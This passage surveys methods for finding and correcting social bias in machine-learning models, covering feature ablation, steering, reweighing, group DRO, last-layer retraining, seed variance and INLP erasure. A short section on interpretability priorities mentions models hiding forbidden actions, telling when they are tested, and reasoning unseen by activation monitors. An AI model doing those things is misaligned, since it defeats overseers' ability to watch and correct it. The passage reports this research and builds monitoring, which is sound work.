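In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) used these features to test whether a model can lose a stereotype and still recognise the group concerned. They gave lists of eight names or professions to Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with about nine billion weights, and had it label each item. In five separate tasks, the model labelled names by race or gender, and professions by race, gender or education level. The dataset has a correct answer for each name, but a profession has no correct race or gender, so lopsided answers on those two tasks reflect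 a stereotype.

The researchers ranked the features in two ways. The correlation ranking favours features that are active when a particular group is present. The attribution ranking favours features that affect the answer:

effect of a feature = log p(answer | feature as it is) − log p(answer | feature set to 0)

They estimated this effect with integrated gradients because there were too many features to switch off one at a time. They then ablated the 100 highest-ranked features in each layer by setting them to zero, and repeated the tasks.

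The bias score is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For race and gender, the score is zero when the model gives a profession every label equally often. For education, the score compares the model's answers with American labour statistics.

| Features switched off | Change in bias for professions | Accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|
| Race of names, by attribution | race: −34.2% | 94.9% → 92.9% |
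| Race of names, by correlation | race: +23.6% | 94.9% → 95.2% |
| Race of names, on both lists | race: +96% | 94.9% → 95.1% |
| Gender of names, by attribution | gender: −6.1% | 87.3% → 88.0% |
| Gender of names, by correlation | gender: −4.4% | 87.3% → 87.5% |
| Education of professions, by attribution | education: +75.5% | not applicable |
| Education of professions, by correlation | education: −30.7% | not applicable |

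Switching off the features that affected the model's answers about race cut the racial stereotype by a third and lowered accuracy on names by two points. Switching off the features that merely correlated with a racial group increased the stereotype. This fits the distinction between information a model has and information it uses. But the third row is hard to explain, because switching off only the features on both lists nearly doubled the bias, even though they are a subset of those in the first row. The features evidently interact, so, as with groups of training examples, their separate effects don't simply add up.

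For education, ablating the attribution-ranked features made the model default to its most common answer. Before the ablation, it gave teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25% of the time. Afterwards, it always gave them a bachelor's. The share of counsellors given a master's fell from 75% to zero. An attribution score measures how much a feature supports the model's answer, whether that answer comes from a stereotype or from knowledge of what a job requires. The ablation therefore probably removed some of that knowledge.

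The correlation-ranked ablation improved the education measure but made some answers less sensible. The model had always given lawyers a doctoral degree, the category that covers American law degrees, but after the ablation it did so only 43% of the time. The lower score means the answers were more spread out, not necessarily more accurate.

The results also depended on the order of the answer. The table comes from prompts in which the model wrote the label after the name or profession. When it had to write the label first, every ablation aimed at race increased racial bias and reduced accuracy on names. An intervention whose effect depends on word order has probably not removed a general association between race and work.

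The evidence for any single profession is limited, because each appeared only eight times per task. Ablating the attribution-ranked race features reduced the imbalance for engineers and sheriffs but increased it for janitors and carpenters. Ablating attribution-ranked features also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, by 30% on average, though by only 3.4% for the race features in the first row.

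The most influential features also did not look like representations of race or gender. Shan and Mueller describe examples that respond to dates, numbers, technical terms and computer code, and they suggest that formal language serves as a proxy for competence, which the model associates with certain groups. Alternatively, removing some of these features may disturb the model's answers because they help it produce a strictly formatted list.

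A test on ordinary sentences further supports the gender result. The model had to identify whom a pronoun referred to. On the 240 sentences where the pronoun went against a job's gender stereotype, the attribution-ranked ablation raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%. Accuracy on the full set of 720 sentences also rose slightly. But the correlation-ranked ablation reached 78.6% on the same 240 sentences, so this test shows little difference between the two rankings.

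### A direction for expertise

A bias might also be present in a network without appearing in its answers. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for this by measuring how expert a model represents its user to be. They wrote one set of sentences in which a user sounds experienced and another in which the user sounds like a beginner. They averaged a middle layer's activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other:

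e = average activations (expert) − average activations (beginner)

The result is a direction, e. A user's expertise score is how far the activations at the end of the prompt, h, lie along e, calculated as h · e / ‖e‖.

The researchers tested whether the direction affects the output by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction e to the activations h during a run, so that h becomes h + αe. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on work-related questions from 20 occupations. Steering towards expertise generally made the answers harder to read, as measured by word and sentence length and the share of uncommon words. Steering the other way made them simpler.

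Steering also affected hiring decisions on 111 résumés for an IT job, each with a name that suggested the applicant's race and sex.

| Model | Hired, steered towards beginner | Hired, no steering | Hired, steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The direction can therefore change decisions, but this doesn't show that the models normally use it to make them. In Llama-3-8B, rejected applicants had slightly higher expertise scores than accepted ones. Steering along directions for "collaboration" and "adaptability" also changed that model's hiring rate, and most of the directions the researchers derived for work-related qualities were similar to one another. The expertise direction may therefore partly represent a general impression of a good worker.

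For the main test, Fuentes and Mueller added a phrase such as "For reference, I'm a woman" to each question and collected 10,000 answers per group. The expertise scores were mostly sensible. They were higher for adults than for children, and usually higher for graduates than for people who had never been to college. But they also varied with characteristics that are not evidence of expertise. Gemma-2-2B scored White and Black users above Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users, so not every difference matched a familiar stereotype.

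The reading level of the answers mostly did not differ by race or between men and women. However, users who said they had a high income generally got more complex answers. Stating the user's occupation usually narrowed the gaps in expertise scores for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but often widened them for Gemma-2-9B.

These results support only the claim that some models represent users from different groups differently even when one measure of their answers shows no difference. Reading level is a narrow measure, and answers at the same reading level could still differ in quality or tone. The hiring task offers weaker support than the paper's main text suggests. Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or sex, but according to the appendix, neither did expertise scores. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the four groups' average scores were all between 67.0 and 67.3. The study also used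 fixed templates and models with nine billion weights or fewer.

An internal difference with no visible effect could still produce one under a new prompt or after further training. Fuentes and Mueller raise this possibility but do not test it.

### Do the findings agree?

Studies have located bias in different parts of the network. Vig and colleagues found the most influential heads near the middle of GPT-2 and the most influential neurons near the input. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, found most bias neurons near the output. They studied three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Olmo-3-7B, in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. In the Llama model, most of the neurons were in the last two of 32 layers, except those for disability, many of which were in the early layers.

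Different methods probably explain part of the disagreement. Vig and colleagues changed a word and measured neurons at that word, where the early layers have just begun to process it. Gamboa and colleagues asked the model to fill a blank with a word such as "Women" or "Men", and looked for neurons that widened the gap between the two words' probabilities. Neurons near the output can affect that choice directly. The two teams also studied different models, so the results don't establish a general rule about where bias is located.

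The studies agree more on the value of causal measures. Gamboa and colleagues also tried selecting neurons that were active mainly for stereotyped sentences, without checking their effect on the output. Switching these neurons off reduced bias by 1% to 20%. Switching off the neurons that widened the gap reduced bias by 22% to 85%, but the models also lost general knowledge.

| Model | Bias score | Accuracy on general questions |
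|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 → 0.07 | 53.5% → 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 → 0.47 | 57.1% → 52.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 → 0.29 | 41.0% → 39.5% |

The bias test used questions about two people, such as which of them did something wrong, without enough information to answer them. The correct answer is "unknown", and the score measures how often the model picks the stereotyped person instead. A damaged model that chose between the two people at random would also score close to zero. Llama's loss of ten points on general questions suggests that damage may explain some of its large improvement.

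There is also evidence that biases in different languages, and different kinds of bias, involve partly different neurons. The neurons for any two languages overlapped by at most 31%, with especially little overlap between Filipino and the other languages. The overlap between two kinds of bias, such as age and disability, ranged from 11% to 81%. A developer who finds the neurons behind a gender stereotype in English can't assume that switching them off will work in Filipino, or that it will leave other biases unchanged.

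### Finding the place does not tell you where to edit

Many researchers have assumed that the best place to change a behaviour is where they found it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption with facts instead of biases in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew, such as which country Paris is in, and located each one by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. First, they added random noise to the subject, "Paris", so that the model could no longer give the answer. Then they restored the original activations of a few layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's original probability returned.

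Next, they edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer, and repeated this at different layers. If location mattered, edits should have worked best at the layers where tracing had found the fact. But the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results explained only another 0.1%.

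The main editing method's high success rate partly explains that figure. The method succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

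They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, tracing can correctly identify where the model normally carries a fact without showing where an edit would work.

The study covered short factual sentences in two older models, so applying it to bias is an inference. If bias works similarly, a developer who has located a stereotype should still try corrections in several places and compare the results. A successful correction would not prove that the bias had been in the place corrected, because a change elsewhere might have worked just as well. In that case, the network may have several internal sources of the same bias.

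This is consistent with the success of attribution rankings in the ablation experiments. An attribution score estimates the effect of switching a feature off, so it should predict the result of doing that on the same task. It is much less informative about the effect of rewriting weights, or of switching the feature off in a different task. Developers also use directions to remove information about a protected attribute from a network, and they have to test the result separately too.

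### Interpretability at the end of 2026

Two of the leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand how networks work, but now concentrates more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith and several co-authors describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

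One reason for Anthropic's change is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way, so a model's stated reasons may reveal less than they used to. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents in which models behaved badly. These investigations often depend on what the model was representing when it acted.

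Simple tools have sometimes been enough for this work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites an Anthropic study of whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested, in which steering worked better than more complex methods. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. Lindsey writes that as models do more reasoning without writing it out, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect their activations directly.

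These priorities centre on misconduct such as cyberattacks and attempts to hide forbidden actions, but similar tools could help audit a model for bias. An employer with access to a model's activations could record an expertise score for every applicant and look for gaps between groups with similar qualifications. The employer would then have to steer or patch the model on its own job applications to learn whether those gaps affect the model's decisions. Outside auditors can do this only if the developer gives them access to the network. These bias studies looked inside only open models with about nine billion weights or fewer.

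## Retraining on altered data or an altered goal

Once developers suspect a source of bias, they can change it and retrain the model. In the hospital case, retraining with a better label removed most of the bias in a trial run. Often nobody has a better label, so developers change something else. *SWiFT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) groups the options by timing. Developers can alter the data before training, the goal during training, or the model's outputs or some of its weights afterwards.

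### Reweighing the training cases

Reweighing leaves every record as it is but changes how much each one counts. A case from group g with label y gets the weight

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

P(g) is the share of all cases that come from the group, P(y) is the share that have the label, and P(g, y) is the share that have both. The top of the fraction is therefore the share that such cases would have if group and label were unrelated. Suppose an employer has records of 50 applicants from group A, of whom it accepted 30, and 50 from group B, of whom it accepted 10. (The numbers are invented.)

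| | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepted | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 20 |
| A, rejected | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 30 |
| B, accepted | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 20 |
| B, rejected | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 30 |

During training, the program multiplies the error on each case by its weight. A mistake about an accepted applicant from B now counts three times as much as one about an accepted applicant from A. Both groups have a weighted acceptance rate of 40%, so an input that reveals only group membership no longer helps predict the label.

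Reweighing addresses an unwanted link between group and label, but it doesn't correct any labels. If managers wrongly rejected ten of the 40 rejected applicants from B, those ten still count as rejections, each with a weight of 0.75, and the model still learns to reject people with the same qualifications. If the labels are right and the groups differ, reweighing pushes the model towards equal selection rates and away from equality on other measures that can't be equal across the groups at the same time.

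Weights also have little effect in large networks. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that such a network can fit every training case almost perfectly. Its error on each case is then close to zero, so multiplying that error by 0.67 or by 2 makes little difference.

### Training for the worst-served group

Sagawa and colleagues changed the training goal. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases, whereas their method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

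minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L_g for the average loss in group g. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on 900 men and 0.9 on 100 women, and another has 0.25 on the men and 0.4 on the women. The first has the lower average loss (0.18 versus 0.265), so ordinary training favors it. Group DRO favors the second because its worst group has a loss of 0.4 instead of 0.9. In practice, the program gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses during training, and scales each case's effect on the model by its group's weight.

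Sagawa and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with a method related to reweighing that gives every group equal weight. They used three of the datasets on which Jain and colleagues later tested D3M, and defined each group by a label and a misleading feature, such as waterbirds on land. These are the accuracies for the worst group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
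|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points. It also worked only when the researchers kept the network from fitting the training data too closely, by penalising large weights or stopping early. When they trained to the end on CelebA with the usual settings, the original goal and group DRO both gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. By then the network had learned nearly every training picture, including those of the rarest group, so the highest group loss was already near zero and group DRO could barely lower it further.

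Group DRO suits a bias that arises because a group is rare and training minimizes average loss. It requires the group membership of every training case and protects only the listed groups. It also measures loss against the recorded label, so, like D3M, it would have found no badly served group in the hospital case.

Later methods try to find the groups themselves. *Debiasify* (Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues, 2024) sorts the activations in an early layer into clusters whose members tend to share features such as sex or background, then trains the network to represent the clusters within each class similarly. On Waterbirds, its accuracy for the worst group was 2.49 points higher than group DRO's, although it used no group labels. On 16,012 skin images with three possible diagnoses, it beat the next best method by about 3 points for the worst combination of diagnosis and skin tone, but its accuracy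 there was only 59.2%.

### Making the attribute hard to read

Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which tries to predict the protected attribute from the first network's activations. The two train in turn. The adversary learns to predict the attribute better, while the first network learns to make good decisions and to make the adversary fail:

loss of the first network = decision loss − λ × adversary's loss

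The number λ sets how much weight training gives to hiding the attribute relative to deciding correctly. Because the adversary searches for proxies, the method targets even combinations of inputs that nobody has listed. But developers must know the attribute for the training cases, and the adversary's failure shows only that this adversary could not predict the attribute. This method also leaves wrong labels uncorrected. If the attribute is closely tied to information the decision needs, hiding the attribute damages that information too. Yan and colleagues note that corrections during training often lower accuracy for both groups.

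Distorting the inputs can have a similar effect without group labels. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) randomly rotated, stretched, shrank and warped medical images before training, to make it harder for a network to learn a patient's race, age or sex from them. They used 194,359 chest X-rays and 1,195 brain scans. On the X-rays, training on distorted images reduced the disparity in error rates by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. For detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, the reductions were 53% for age and 31% for sex.

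None of these disparities disappeared. The brain-scan results are less certain because the test set had only 243 images and Wang and colleagues used the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) throughout the study.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network may have learned the features it needs but give them too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this on the Waterbirds pictures, in which the background is a shortcut for identifying the bird. A network trained on these pictures was right about only 73.8% of the group it did worst on. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, this rose to 93.7%. Even a network trained without any birds against the "wrong" background improved from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds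 but relied too heavily on the backgrounds.

The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of the activations before it. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore keep all the earlier layers fixed and fit a new last layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. This takes minutes on one graphics processor, even for large image models. The method works better with pictures that the network has not trained on, and someone has to label their groups. It can't supply a feature that the network never learned. In one experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. The network was supposed to learn from the photograph, but the digit always matched the label. A new last layer could not fully recover the difference between cars and trucks, which was harder to learn than the digit.

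*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) repeated the method on Waterbirds and on pictures of skin growths. Almost half of the harmless growths had a coloured patch stuck beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. The team pasted patches into some pictures of malignant growths for the retraining and test sets.

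| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Land bird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Land bird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Harmless, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Harmless, patch | 100% | 95.8% |

On Waterbirds, the two neglected groups gained far more than the others lost. On the skin pictures, the model found many more cancers but raised many more false alarms about patients without a patch. Part of this change may be due to the higher share of cancers in the retraining data rather than the patches. About 12% of the original training pictures were malignant, compared with half of those used for retraining, and a model trained on more cancers will generally diagnose cancer more often. Before retraining, a pasted patch also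 made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant pictures, so the pasted patches may not have affected the model as real ones did.

Le and colleagues then mapped which parts of the picture activated individual neurons. Some neurons responded only to the growth and others mainly to the patch, and retraining could keep the first kind and switch off the second. A third kind responded to the growth in pictures without a patch, but to the patch in pictures that had one. A new last layer can give such a neuron more or less weight, but it can't separate the two responses. The team warns that the maps may be inaccurate.

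To change the earlier layers as well, Yan and colleagues estimate how much each of the network's weights contributes to the error gap between groups and how much it contributes to correct predictions. They then briefly retrain the network, making larger changes to the weights that matter mainly for the gap. The method requires a balanced dataset no more than a quarter the size of the original training set. In their tests on skin images and chest X-rays, it reduced bias related to sex, skin tone and age while keeping accuracy competitive.

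### Moving the threshold instead

The easiest correction is to give each group its own threshold without changing the model. Whether this undoes the harm depends on how the model disadvantages the group. Suppose a hiring model subtracts 4 points from every woman's score. Lowering the threshold for women by 4 points then produces exactly the decisions the model would have made without the subtraction. Now suppose half the women have taken a career break, and the model subtracts 8 points from their scores and nothing from the other women's. The average loss is still 4 points, but after the same correction, women who took a break are still 4 points short and the other women have a 4-point advantage.

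Thresholds can therefore equalise a chosen rate between groups, whatever the cause of the gap, but they can't repair the ranking within a group. The employer also has to know each applicant's group when deciding, which none of the retraining methods requires. If the chosen rate depends on the true outcome, as the false negative rate does, wrong labels will lead to the wrong thresholds. A related approach reverses unfavourable decisions about members of a disadvantaged group when the model is unsure. Yan and colleagues object that changing people's results this way can be unfair to individuals.

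### When a model has two shortcuts

Waterbirds has one misleading feature, and the researchers know what it is. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a dataset with two misleading features. The model has to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each picture also has a background (such as an alley or a forest road) and an extra object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the pictures, only the background matches in 4.75%, only the object matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%, which is 20 pictures out of 8,000. In the test pictures, all combinations are equally common.

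The researchers measured how many percentage points a model's accuracy dropped when one or both cues did not match, compared with its accuracy on pictures distributed like the training data. In the table, "Labels used" means the shortcuts that the correction was given labels for.

| Training | Labels used | Loss, odd background | Loss, odd object | Loss, both odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
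| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| New last layer | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| New last layer | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| New last layer | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

When group DRO used only the background labels, the model relied much less on the background but more than twice as much on the object. With only the object labels, the reverse happened. Both cues are easy to learn and predict the answer well, so when training penalizes reliance on one, the model can still use the other. The last column shows some improvement in every case, so an auditor who looked only at the worst group would miss the growing reliance on the second shortcut.

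Methods that infer the shortcut have the same problem. Just Train Twice, for example, trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the cases the first got wrong. When the first network made one pass through the data, the final model lost 8.1 points with an odd background and 13.3 with an odd object. When it made two passes, the losses were 23.3 and 5.3. Li and colleagues attribute this to the order in which networks learn the shortcuts. After one pass, a network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of pictures and the object in 60.6%, but after two passes both figures were about 71%. The first network's mistakes therefore reveal whichever shortcut it is using when training stops.

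The problem also occurs with ordinary photographs. Many pictures of cartons in ImageNet carry a Chinese watermark, and a standard network trained on ImageNet treats the watermark as a sign of a carton. Adding a watermark to every test picture reduced the network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining with altered textures made the network rely less on texture but more on the watermark.

Li and colleagues studied only pictures, but application forms also contain many proxies. A lender that trains its model not to use postcodes could make it rely more on surnames, and the correction would appear to have worked if the lender tested only for postcodes. The lender should check all the proxies it knows about after each correction. Li and colleagues' own remedy is to train several last layers, each on pictures with one cue altered, and combine them. This reduced the three losses on UrbanCars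 to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. Developers who use it don't need to label individual pictures, but they must know what the shortcuts are.

### Correcting a bias without naming it

A method published in October 2026 removes that requirement. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) applies it to CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Many developers use CLIP's activations as inputs for their own classifiers without retraining CLIP. The method learns a correction to these activations in four steps.

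1. Compare the activations of every two UrbanCars training pictures that have different labels, which makes 16 million pairs.
2. Keep the 986 most similar pairs. A city car and a truck that look almost the same to CLIP usually have something irrelevant in common. In 94.8% of these pairs, the two pictures had the same type of background or object, compared with 18.1% of all the pairs.
3. Add a similar number of pairs that have the same label but unusually different activations.
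4. Train a single linear transformation that pushes the first set of pairs apart and pulls the second set together, then fit an ordinary classifier to the transformed activations.

The team compared this with PRISM, a 2025 method in which a language model predicts likely biases from the class names. The table gives accuracy on all test pictures and on the worst group of each kind.

| Correction | All pictures | Odd background | Odd object | Both odd |
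|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 68.6% | 65.3% | 38.7% |
| PRISM, with guessed biases | 61.5% | 32.3% | 33.1% | 3.2% |
| PRISM, told the true biases | 67.9% | 49.2% | 45.2% | 17.7% |
| Pushing similar pairs apart | 90.6% | 85.2% | 83.6% | 81.2% |

PRISM made the classifier worse even when the researchers specified the shortcuts. This is probably because CLIP represents backgrounds and objects in overlapping ways, so removing one leaves part of the other behind and may also remove information about the car. The new method improved every column, so it didn't reduce one shortcut by strengthening the other.

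These accuracies are not directly comparable with the losses that Li and colleagues measured, because they trained a different network from start to finish. Each of the eight test groups has only about 62 pictures, so one picture changes a group's accuracy by about 1.6 points, but an improvement of more than 40 points is far too large for that to matter. The gains were smaller on datasets with one shortcut. On Waterbirds, for example, accuracy for the worst group rose from 73.7% to 80.0%.

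The method assumes that when two very similar cases have different labels, the similarity is misleading and the labels are right. In decisions about people, the labels may be the misleading part. If managers accepted a man and rejected an equally qualified woman, the two applications would be such a pair. Pushing them apart would strengthen whatever distinguishes them, which could be their sex. Mertia and colleagues tested the method only on pictures of cars, birds, faces and human activities, where the labels are much less open to dispute than a hiring decision.

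### Lucky runs

Retraining can change a group error gap even if the correction does nothing, because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the cases. The random seed determines all of these choices. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained the same small network 50 times on American census data to predict who has a high income. They measured the average gap between men and women in true and false positive rates. The gap varied widely from run to run, while overall performance varied much less. The gap also varied widely when they applied reweighing or either of two other corrections.

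Almost all of the variation came from the order of the data. When the researchers fixed the order and changed only the starting weights, the gap rose and fell in nearly the same way in every run, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they fixed the starting weights and changed the order, the correlation was 0.04. The most recent training cases have the strongest effect, especially on small groups. High-income women were the rarest group in the data, and the model's predictions about them changed during training almost twice as often as for any other group.

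Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied a different source of chance, the sample of people in the training data. They trained 101 models, each on a new random sample of the same records. For about half the defendants in the COMPAS data, at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority about whether the person would reoffend. For nearly a quarter, the models were split almost evenly, so the prediction depended on which model a court happened to use.

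Individual models also differed greatly in their error rates for each group. But when Cooper and colleagues combined many models and withheld a prediction whenever the models disagreed too much, the gaps between groups nearly vanished on most of the standard datasets. On COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was between 1.8 and 3 percentage points. ProPublica studied the commercial COMPAS score, while Cooper and colleagues trained new models on the same defendants, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Some of the improvement comes from leaving out the hardest cases. With one type of model, almost half of the COMPAS defendants would have received no prediction, and someone else would have had to decide their cases.

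A lucky training run can look like a successful correction. Suppose a model's gap varies by chance from one training run to the next, with any value between 4 and 12 points equally likely, and the model in use has a gap of 10. A developer tries ten versions of a correction that has no effect and keeps the one with the smallest gap. On average, that gap will be about 4.7 points, so the developer can report that the correction halved the bias. The chosen model may really treat the groups more equally, but the correction did not cause the improvement, and the next routine retraining will probably undo it.

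To test a correction fairly, researchers train the model many times with it and many times without it, then compare the two sets of gaps. Some improvements are much larger than the variation between runs. In the Waterbirds experiment by Le and colleagues, worst-group accuracy rose by 20 points, while the standard deviation across five runs was below 2. Small differences between methods are much less certain. For example, Bayasi and colleagues report a lead of 1.15 points on Waterbirds over the best earlier method without group labels, averaged over three runs. Ganesh and colleagues cite a re-examination of corrections for models of clinical text that found no statistically significant improvement once the researchers allowed for chance.

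Training a model many times takes a lot of computing, but Ganesh and colleagues found a check that needs only one run. Once the model's accuracy had settled, they saved a version after every pass through the data. The gaps in these versions varied about as much as the gaps in separate runs, so 50 versions from one run gave much the same information as 50 runs, with a fiftieth of the computing. They also found that a developer can deliberately change the gap by rearranging the data for a single final pass. This could shrink the gap about as much as standard corrections did, or widen it even in a model that already had a correction, with little effect on overall accuracy.

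## Erasing a protected attribute inside the model

Erasure edits a network's activations while it runs, without changing its weights or training data. It aims to keep information about a protected attribute from reaching the layers that make the decision. Adversarial training has the same aim but has to happen while the network is learning. Developers can apply erasure to a finished network, usually with little computation.

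### Subtracting a direction

Suppose researchers have found a direction u, scaled to length 1, along which a network's activations differ between men and women. For an applicant with activations h, the product h · u measures how far h lies along that direction. Erasure subtracts that part, an operation called a projection:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

In an invented example, a network has only two activations and u = (0.6, 0.8). A man with h = (5, 10) lies 11 units along u, and a woman with h = (2, 6) lies 6 units along it. After the subtraction, both have the activations (−1.6, 1.2). The rest of the network receives identical activations for any two applicants who differ only along u, while differences in other directions remain.

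Researchers first tried this on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Programs learn these lists from text and give similar lists to words used in similar ways. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues derived a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she", and measured a word's bias by how far it lay along that direction. They then subtracted the direction from words that are not gendered by definition, such as "nurse", which reduced the measured bias of those words to zero.

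Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked instead at which words were close to one another. Subtracting a single direction hardly changes which words are neighbors. After the subtraction, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which had also been associated with women.

The researchers took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half biased toward male and half toward female, and had a program sort their corrected embeddings into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction. A classifier trained on the corrected embeddings of 1,000 words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before. The researchers also tested embeddings trained to confine gender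 to one number, which users could then discard. For these, the clusters matched the original bias 85.6% of the time, and the classifier was 96.5% accurate.

Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. A résumé classifier trained on biased records using the corrected embeddings could still learn to prefer words associated with men.

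### Repeating the projection

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed learning many directions from the data and removing them. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps.

1. Train a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the protected attribute.
2. Scale its weights to length 1 to get a direction u₁, and subtract that direction from all the activations. The classifier now gives everyone the same score.
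3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations, subtract its direction u₂, and continue until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

The directions are at right angles to one another, so the result after n rounds is

h′ = h − (h · u₁)u₁ − (h · u₂)u₂ − … − (h · uₙ)uₙ

On word embeddings, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender association from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions that people had chosen, such as "woman" minus "man", left it at 80.7%. Evidently, people would not have thought to list many of the directions that carried gender.

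The two clusters disappeared as well, and the type of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance. But a small neural network could still recover gender from the corrected embeddings with 85% accuracy. A profession's original bias also still correlated with the share of its neighbours that had been associated with men or women, at 0.73 compared with 0.85 before the correction.

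Ravfogel and colleagues also tested how INLP affects decisions, using 393,423 short biographies from the web. A classifier predicted each person's profession, out of 28, from activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. For each profession, they measured the difference between the shares of men and women whom the classifier identified correctly, and combined these differences into one figure. INLP reduced this figure from 0.184 to 0.095, but also lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%.

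Their results with word embeddings suggest that erasure can do more than deleting obvious signals from the text. Before any correction, the gap in a profession correlated strongly with the share of women in it (0.90). Earlier researchers reported 0.71 after removing all names and pronouns from the biographies. INLP reduced the correlation to 0.43 without removing them.

### Equal means and LEACE

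Each round of INLP can also remove useful information, and the BERT experiment used 300 classifiers. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) uses a single projection that removes the direction between the two groups' mean activations. This blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the embeddings less.

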